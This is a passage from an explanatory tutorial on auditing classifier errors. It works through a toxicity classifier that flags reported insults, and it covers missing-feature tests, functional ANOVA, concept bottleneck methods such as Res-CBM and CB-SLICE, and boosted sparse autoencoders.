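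### Testing the description

Some students in the study wanted to try their descriptions on more images. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should also look for examples that contradict a description, since most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that support it. An auditor can do both by hand.

1. Write the description so that someone can apply it without seeing the classifier's score or the label.
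2. Gather new comments that fit it, from sources the audit didn't use. Choose them by the description and not by their similarity to the top-scoring comments.
3. Gather near-misses, each of which lacks one part of the description.
4. Have people label all the comments without seeing the classifier's answers, then compare the error rates.

Suppose the description is "non-toxic comments that put an insult in quotation marks to report it", and the test gives these results.

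| New comments | Correct label | Number | Flagged as toxic | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an insult in quotation marks | Non-toxic | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| Report an insult without quotation marks | Non-toxic | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Quote harmless words | Non-toxic | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Insult someone directly | Toxic | 50 | 47 | 6% |

Quotation marks alone don't explain the failure, because the error rate is low for harmless quotations. The rate is high for insults reported without quotation marks, so the description is too narrow and should cover any comment that reports an insult. With 50 comments of each kind, the difference between 58% and 54% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way, so quotation marks could still have some effect.

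The classifier correctly flagged 94% of the direct insults, but it also wrongly flagged more than half of the reported insults. A classifier that reacted to insulting words and often ignored who was using them would produce the same pattern, so the low error rate on direct insults doesn't show that this classifier handles insults well.

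## Decomposing the model to name the missing feature

A tested description shows moderators which comments the classifier gets wrong, but to repair the classifier, engineers also need to know what information would prevent the errors. That information is a missing feature if the classifier doesn't have it, doesn't encode it or doesn't use it. In the running example, the near-misses suggest that the missing feature is whether the writer is reporting someone else's words, which is called "quotation" in the examples below.

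Several methods for naming a missing feature rely on model decomposition, which means writing a model or its errors as a combination of parts that someone can inspect separately. It helps to know what could have gone wrong before choosing a method.

### Five causes and their tests

The same 60 false alarms could have any of five causes, and the right repair depends on which one it is.

| Cause | Running example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
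|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier never receives the feature | The site strips out quotation marks and sends each comment without its thread | Add the feature to the auditor | The auditor finds the bias only with the added feature |
| The classifier receives the feature but doesn't encode it | The internal layers keep only how insulting the words are | Train a probe on the layers | The probe does no better than chance |
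| The classifier encodes the feature but doesn't use it | The last layer gives quotation no weight | Refit the last layer | Errors fall although the other layers stay fixed |
| The classifier gets the feature wrong | It recognises quotation marks but misses "she called me" | Correct the concept by hand | The final answer becomes right |
| The combination was rare in training | The training data contain many insults and many quotations but few quoted insults | Count training examples | There are few, and errors fall after adding more |

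The first test compares two auditors, one trained on exactly the text that the classifier receives and the other on that text plus a quotation label supplied by people. If 100 quoted insults and 100 direct insults look identical once the site has stripped them, the best possible classifier would score them all at 0.5. The first auditor would find an average residual of zero, while the second would find +0.5 for the quoted insults and −0.5 for the direct ones. The first auditor could also find zero because it is too simple to detect a feature that the text does contain, so it helps to ask people to sort the stripped comments into quoted and direct insults. If they can't, the stripped text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

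A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a feature from a model's internal activations. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) used linear probes, each trained on 50 pairs of images, with one image in each pair containing the feature and the other lacking it. For comments, each pair should contain the same insult, reported in one comment and used directly in the other, or the probe may learn to detect insults instead. On 100 new comments, half of each kind, random guessing would get 59 or more right only about 4% of the time. If a linear probe fails, that shows only that no weighted sum of that layer's activations reveals the feature, so the tester should also try earlier layers and a more flexible probe.

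A successful probe doesn't show that the classifier uses what it encodes. Suppose the last layer receives one number for insults and another for quotations but gives the second no weight. Every comment with an insult then gets log-odds of 2.2, or a score of 0.90. If refitting the layer gives quotation a weight of −4, a quoted insult drops to log-odds of −1.8, or a score of 0.14, while a direct insult stays at 0.90. Kim and colleagues did something similar in the face study. Retraining only the last two layers removed most of the errors on darker-skinned women, so the earlier layers probably already encoded most of what the network needed.

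A tester can correct a concept by hand only if the model represents that concept explicitly. With other models, the tester can edit the input instead, for example by adding quotation marks to a reported insult. In the earlier test of the description, the classifier did about as badly on reported insults with quotation marks as on those without, so a failure to recognise unmarked quotations is probably not the main cause of the errors.

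For the last test, suppose 2,000 training comments contain an insult and only 20 of them report the insult rather than make it. A classifier that treats every insult as toxic is right on 99% of these comments, so training does little to teach it the exception. But models sometimes learn rare combinations well, so a low count is only weak evidence that a shortage of examples causes the errors. Adding examples, retraining and measuring the errors again gives stronger evidence.

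More than one cause can apply. A rare combination may be why the classifier never learned to encode or use a feature. Someone with only black-box access can add features to the auditor and edit inputs, but can't train a probe or refit a layer.

### Splitting an auditor into effects

All five tests need a candidate feature. One source of candidates is the auditor itself, but an auditor made of several hundred boosted trees is too complicated to read. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) rewrites such a function as a sum of simpler ones. For two features, the sum is

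F(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Here f₀ is the average of F, f₁ and f₂ are the effects of each feature alone, and f₁₂ is the interaction, which contains only what the other parts can't express. With more features, the sum also includes interactions among three or more. If the features are independent, f₁ at a given value of x₁ is the average of F at that value, minus f₀, and f₁₂ is what remains after subtracting the other three parts from F. *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), gives the formula for any number of features.

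Suppose comments with only an insult, only a quotation, both, and neither are equally common, and the auditor predicts a residual of 0.58 for comments with both and zero for the rest. The average prediction is 0.58/4 = 0.145. The average for comments with an insult is 0.58/2 = 0.29, so the effect of an insult is 0.29 − 0.145 = 0.145. The effect of a quotation is the same.

| Comment contains | Auditor's prediction | Mean | Effect of insult | Effect of quotation | Interaction |
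|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and quotation | 0.58 | 0.145 | +0.145 | +0.145 | +0.145 |
| Insult only | 0 | 0.145 | +0.145 | −0.145 | −0.145 |
| Quotation only | 0 | 0.145 | −0.145 | +0.145 | −0.145 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.145 | −0.145 | −0.145 | +0.145 |

Although the bias requires both features, the decomposition splits it into a constant, two single effects and an interaction, all of the same size. The interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the auditor's predictions, and the single effects account for the rest. Someone who reads the single effects as separate findings would report one bias against insults and another against quotations, even though the scores are right on average for direct insults and harmless quotations. The reader should add the parts back together for each kind of comment before naming a group.

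The table also shows why a linear auditor earlier predicted 0.435 for quoted insults. That figure is the mean plus the two single effects, without the interaction.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that "both" and "either" contain the same kind of interaction, which depends only on whether exactly one of the two conditions holds. The formulas for the two differ in the mean and in the sign of the interaction.

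They also explain why the split needs a fixed rule. The same predictions can come from a single table with 0.58 in one cell and no separate effects, or from the four parts above, and a reader would draw different conclusions from each. Their algorithm turns any set of trees into the standard form. Each leaf of a two-level tree tests at most two features, so the algorithm first adds up all the leaves that test the same pair in one table. The remaining steps are shown below for the table with 0.58 in one cell.

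1. Subtract each row's average from the row and add it to the effect of that row's feature. The insult row has an average of 0.29, so its cells change from 0.58 and 0 to 0.29 and −0.29.
2. Do the same for the columns. Their averages are 0.145 and −0.145, which leaves 0.145 or −0.145 in every cell.
3. Move the average of each single effect into the overall mean. The effect of insults changes from 0.29 and 0 to 0.145 and −0.145.
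4. If a row or column average is no longer zero, repeat.

With equal weights, one pass is enough. Otherwise, Lengerich and colleagues prove that each pass at least halves the amount still to be moved.

### Unequal groups and dependent features

The four kinds of comment are rarely equally common, and the sizes of the effects depend on how common each one is. Suppose the 1,000 comments consist of 100 quoted insults, 100 direct insults, 100 harmless quotations and 700 comments with neither feature, and the auditor's predictions are as before. The mean is now 0.058, an insult and a quotation each have an effect of 0.169, and the interaction for quoted insults is 0.185. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of weights sometimes changed the effects dramatically on real data, so a report of an effect should always state the weights.

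In this data set, insults and quotations are also dependent, since half of the comments with an insult contain a quotation, compared with an eighth of the others. The formula for independent features would give quoted insults an interaction of only 0.058. Ferrere and colleagues explain that this formula does not isolate the pure interaction when features are dependent. The general definition requires the interaction to have a weighted average of zero at each value of each feature.

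For two yes-or-no features, this means the interaction in each cell is a constant divided by the cell's share of the data. It has a plus sign if both features or neither are present, and a minus sign otherwise. Here the constant is about 0.0185, which gives 0.185 for quoted insults and 0.026 for comments with neither feature. A cell with very few comments can therefore have a large interaction even though there is very little evidence for it.

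If a cell is empty, the split isn't unique. When every quotation in the audit set contains an insult, an auditor can't separate the effect of quotations from the effect of combining quotations with insults. Ferrere and colleagues rule out such gaps by assuming that the density of the data never falls to zero. An auditor can fill the gaps by collecting near-misses, in this case quotations without insults.

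Ferrere and colleagues found that single effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output. Groups defined by three conditions may still be common, because they also produce single effects and pairwise interactions. Suppose an auditor predicts 0.58 when three independent conditions, each true half the time, all hold, and 0 otherwise. The three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction each have a size of 0.0725, so the three-way interaction accounts for only a seventh of the variance.

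### When the feature isn't on the list

Functional ANOVA can identify only features in the auditor's data. Suppose nobody recorded quotations, and the auditor knows only whether a comment contains an insult. If 300 comments contain insults, and the 100 quoted insults have an average residual of 0.58 while the other 200 average zero, the average over all 300 is 58/300, or about 0.193. The decomposition then consists of a mean and an effect of insults. This looks simple and convincing, but it leads the auditor to attribute the errors to a proxy, a feature correlated with the missing one.

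Acting on that result would do harm, because subtracting 0.193 from all 300 scores would leave the quoted insults 0.387 too high and make the other 200 scores 0.193 too low. As in Ye and Li's simulations without the group variables, a more flexible auditor wouldn't help unless it could identify the quotations from its other inputs.

With insults alone, the best correction lowers the average squared residual over the 1,000 comments by 0.3 × 0.193², or 0.011. With quotations as well, the reduction is 0.1 × 0.58², or 0.034, three times as much. Comparing these reductions on held-out comments is a simple way to choose between candidate features, though the feature with the largest reduction may still be a proxy for a better one that nobody has proposed.

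### Writing a classifier in terms of concepts

Concept-based methods search the classifier or an embedding for candidates for the missing feature. A concept is a human-readable attribute of an input, such as "contains a quotation". A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone, so a person can see which concepts affected an answer, change one and check whether the answer changes.

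Most deployed classifiers aren't built this way, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues convert existing networks to this form. They train a probe for each concept, score each input along the probes' directions and fit a sparse linear model that predicts the label from these scores. For a network that separates malignant from benign skin lesions, a model with eight concepts reduced the area under the ROC curve only from 0.963 to 0.947. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a model with 170 concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for a linear classifier that used the whole embedding.

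To find out what the list lacked, they kept the concept model fixed and trained a second linear model on the embedding to correct its predictions. This is essentially one round of boosting. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 68.0%, so the embedding contained most of the missing information. But like refitting a last layer, the correction shows only that useful information is there, not what it is.

### Learning and naming what the list lacks

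*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds the naming step. Its method, Res-CBM, uses CLIP to compare images with words, as Domino does.

1. Start with a list of concepts and score each image by how closely it matches each concept's word.
2. Add a few new vectors with random starting values. Keep the part of the model that uses the known concepts fixed while training the vectors to improve its predictions.
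3. Replace one of these vectors with a new one, and train it both to improve predictions and to lie close to a few words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives.
4. Add it to the list of concepts, and repeat until no unnamed vectors remain.

On six data sets with labelled attributes, the method raised average accuracy from 58% to 70%, compared with 77% for a linear classifier on the whole embedding. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM started with 372 concepts, added 15 and reached 67.9% accuracy, about two percentage points below the classifier on the whole embedding.

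The names are less certain than the gains in accuracy. When the original concepts couldn't separate honeybees from dragonflies, the method added "nectar". Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers. But nectar is hard to see in a photograph, so the vector may be detecting flowers in the background, and "nectar" may be the closest word in the bank. Another added concept, "rough", separates hawthorns from peaches and is more plausible because it describes the surface of the fruit. One could test either name by changing the background or the fruit's surface and checking whether the prediction changes.

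High accuracy doesn't validate a list of concepts either. Shang and colleagues point out that if the list has as many independent concepts as the embedding has numbers, the concept scores preserve everything in the embedding. A long enough list of irrelevant words would therefore give the same accuracy.

*Explain via Any Concept*, by Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), describes OpenCBM, which decomposes the weights of the last layer instead of the predictions. It approximates each category's weights as a combination of the concepts a user has listed and calls the remainder the residual. It then finds the concept in a larger bank whose direction is closest to the residual's, subtracts the multiple of that concept that leaves the smallest remainder, and repeats until the residual is small.

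Each step multiplies the squared length of the residual by 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity between the residual and the chosen concept. If c is 0.3 every time, each step removes 9% of the remaining squared length, and 39% of the original is left after ten steps. A long list of weak matches is hard to interpret, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that countless other combinations could reproduce the same weights.

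OpenCBM names features that the classifier uses but the user forgot to list, whereas an auditor wants to find features that the classifier should use but doesn't. If the missing feature is quotation and the last layer gives it no weight, it can't be found from that layer's weights. Res-CBM is easier to adapt to an audit because it trains its new vectors on the true labels. An auditor could replace the concept list with the deployed classifier, keep that classifier fixed, and train the new vectors on an independent embedding to correct the classifier's errors.

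### Why correcting a concept can fail

Adding unnamed vectors to a concept model makes the hand-correction test less reliable. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a comment contains no quotation, and an unnamed vector encodes the same mistake. When a tester changes the quotation concept to "yes", that vector stays the same, so the score may hardly change. The tester could then wrongly conclude that quotation doesn't matter.

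Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling the concepts and the unnamed variables together as a multivariate normal distribution. Correcting a concept then also shifts the unnamed variables that vary with it. For one concept and one unnamed variable, the shift is the size of the correction multiplied by their covariance and divided by the concept's variance. If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's log-odds from −2 to 3 raises the unnamed variable by 3. They also train the model to answer correctly after someone has corrected its concepts. They report that accuracy improves when the concept list is incomplete and that corrections remain effective. But the shift reflects correlation in the training data, so it can be wrong for an unusual group.

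### CB-SLICE

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses such corrections to find both the weak groups and the concepts behind them. The method needs a concept bottleneck model and only the misclassified examples from a validation set.

1. For each error and each concept, set the concept to 0 and then to 1, and measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change.
2. For each category, keep the concepts with the largest average change.
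3. Cluster the errors by their log-odds for these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts.
4. Describe each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cluster an example belongs to.

The score in step 1 is

(1 − p) × D₀ + p × D₁,

where p is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D₀ and D₁ are the changes from setting it to 0 and 1. The changes are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Weighting by p has a drawback. Take the last layer from the earlier example, with log-odds of 2.2 for an insult and a weight of −4 on quotation. If the model gives a quoted insult a 10% probability of containing a quotation, the score for this concept is 0.14. If the model is more confident in its mistake and gives it 1%, the score falls to 0.016, although correcting the concept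 would change the answer even more. When the true concepts are known, an auditor can avoid this by setting each concept to its true value and measuring the fall in the error rate.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four image data sets with known weak groups. As in the Domino tests, precision covers only a reported group's ten most typical members, while purity is the share of the whole reported group that belongs to the known weak group. The table gives results for models trained to predict the concepts first and then the labels.

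| Data set | Precision, CB-SLICE | Precision, best other method | Purity, CB-SLICE | Purity, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

When the concepts and labels were trained together, precision ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. These results are strong, but the comparison gave CB-SLICE an advantage. Konforti and colleagues think it does well partly because it clusters only the errors, and any method would probably find purer groups with the correct answers removed. The concept lists also included the attributes that defined the known groups, such as the background behind a bird, so the tests don't show what happens when the important concept is missing. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete list may make the method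 less effective.

Distinguishing wrong concepts from rare combinations is the most useful step in naming a cause. In one group, the model predicted the wrong size for land birds and classified them as water birds. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" were water birds, so the size error made the wrong classification more likely. The background alone did not explain the errors well, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds pictured on water. In MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, one group contained 3s that the model had misclassified as 2s, which gave a sum of 5 instead of 6.

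In other groups, the model predicted all the listed concepts correctly and still gave the wrong label. In MNIST-Sum, 90% of the training images with two 1s were red. The model recognised both digits in pairs that weren't red, but it failed on these pairs because it had seen few of them. In CelebA, where the task was to predict sex, about 1.5% of men had blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of women. The model tended to misclassify these men. The natural fix would be to add training examples of such combinations, whereas the misread 3s call for better recognition of the digit.

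CB-SLICE picks the concepts that describe a group by their effect on group membership, so a concept can mark the group without causing its errors. Correcting each concept and checking the final label would show whether that concept causes the errors. A concept model built on top of a deployed classifier may also make different mistakes from the classifier, so the tester should first check that the two fail on the same examples.

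### Splitting an embedding into directions

Some methods look for several weak groups in an embedding without a list of concepts. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes one called DIM. For each category of image, DIM takes CLIP embeddings and three signals from the classifier: whether it was right, its raw output and its loss. It then uses partial least squares to find a direction in the embedding and a combination of the signals that vary together as much as possible.

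After finding a direction, DIM subtracts what that direction explains from both the embeddings and the signals, then searches again. As in boosting, each step works on what the earlier steps left unexplained. DIM assigns each validation image to the direction on which it scores highest and reports the directions whose images the classifier labels least accurately. To name these directions, it retrieves similar captioned pictures from a large collection and has a language model summarise the captions.

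The classifier was right 54.6% of the time on aquatic mammals, one category of CIFAR-100, but only 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. Across 20 such categories with five subgroups each, DIM identified 57.5% of the weak subgroups, compared with 52.5% for a version of DIM that ignored the classifier's signals and 35.0% for Domino. If the targets were the worst two subgroups in each category, these rates correspond to 23, 21 and 14 out of 40, and picking two at random from each category would find 16 on average. On Breeds, a harder data set, DIM identified 61.5%, and the version without the signals identified 53.8%.

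The signals therefore helped a little, but much of DIM's success came from how CLIP already organises images. CLIP suits subgroups such as whales, which have common names and a distinctive appearance. A direction labelled "whale" also shows where the classifier fails, but not why. Zhang and colleagues tested a repair by adding pictures that score highly on the weak directions, which raised accuracy on the worst CIFAR-100 subgroup from 24.8% to 35.6%. Pictures chosen by an earlier method with a single direction raised it to 33.7%, so most of the improvement came from extra data in general.

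### Boosting a description of the model

Boosting can also decompose a network's activations without using information about which inputs the network gets wrong. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers can often find a meaning for a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) trains several autoencoders in sequence. The first takes the activations a and outputs a reconstruction, g₁(a). The second reconstructs the remainder, a − g₁(a). Each later autoencoder reconstructs what the earlier ones left, and the final reconstruction is the sum of all the outputs.

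Eight boosted autoencoders explained 99.5% of the variance in the activations of the language model Gemma 2-2B, while a single autoencoder with the same total number of features explained 94.8%. The boosted features were also more consistent across training runs, with an average similarity of 0.58 compared with 0.27. Later autoencoders tended to find narrower features. In one model, the first autoencoder had a feature for programming terms in general, and the last had one for specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

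The residual here is the part of the model's activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Unlike the classifier's residual, it doesn't depend on the true labels. Boosting therefore finds features that the model represents but the dictionary has missed, and it can't find features that the model itself lacks. If the toxicity classifier's layers represent only how insulting the words are, even a perfect reconstruction of those layers will contain no quotation feature, however many autoencoders contribute to it. A feature that the dictionary describes poorly may also be unrelated to any of the classifier's errors.

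A residual auditor can still use the dictionary's features as its representation. A feature that predicts the classifier's errors identifies something that the classifier encodes but may not use correctly. The evidence that such features help with repairs is weak so far. Gadgil and colleagues took classifiers that predicted professions from biographies and had learned to rely on gender, then removed the 20 features most closely related to gender. This closed 1.3% to 6.6% of the accuracy gap to a classifier trained on balanced data when the features came from boosted autoencoders, and 0.6% to 4.7% when they came from the single large autoencoder.

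### Joining the audit to the decomposition

None of the studies above uses a boosting audit to identify a missing feature and then tests that feature. *BehaviorBox*, by Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), comes fairly close but doesn't use boosting. It compares two language models by how much probability each gives to every word in a large set of texts. It joins these probabilities to an embedding of the word in its context and trains a sparse autoencoder on the result. The probabilities make up 70% of each input's magnitude so that they affect the features the autoencoder learns. Another language model then describes the features on which the two models differ most, and the researchers correct or discard poor descriptions.

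The features included archaic spelling, where larger models did better, and dialogue, where chat-trained models did better. These findings were judged mainly by reading examples from the data used to train the autoencoder. The study shows that performance and content can be decomposed together, but it doesn't test why one model does worse.

The following procedure is therefore a proposal. Researchers have tested many of its parts separately, but there is no evidence yet on how well the whole procedure works.

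1. Run a residual audit of the deployed classifier, confirm the leading group on fresh data and test its description against near-misses.
2. Train a small boosted-tree auditor on readable attributes, decompose it with functional ANOVA using the real shares of each kind of comment, and add the parts back together to see which combination carries the bias.
3. Collect other candidate features from people who have read the comments, from a concept bank and from a sparse autoencoder.
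4. Have people label each candidate on the group and its near-misses without seeing the classifier's answers. Add the candidates to the auditor one at a time, and keep those that most reduce the squared residual on held-out comments.
5. For the best candidate, check the classifier's input, train a probe, refit the last layer, correct or edit the feature, and count training examples.
6. Make the repair that the results suggest, and measure the errors again on comments that no earlier step has used.

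In the running example, suppose step 2 points to insults in general. In step 4, adding "contains quotation marks" raises the reduction in the squared residual from 0.011 to 0.020, and adding "reports someone else's words" raises it to 0.034. A probe then identifies reported insults in 90 of 100 new comments, and refitting the last layer cuts the errors in the group from 60 to 15. The classifier evidently encodes the feature but gives it too little weight, probably because the training data contain only 20 reported insults. The engineers can therefore fix most of the problem without retraining the whole network.

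If the probe had been right on only 52 of the 100 comments, refitting the last layer probably wouldn't have helped, and the engineers would have needed to train the lower layers on more reported insults. If people couldn't recognise reported insults from the text the classifier receives, no amount of training on that text would be enough, and the site would have to send the classifier more of the conversation.
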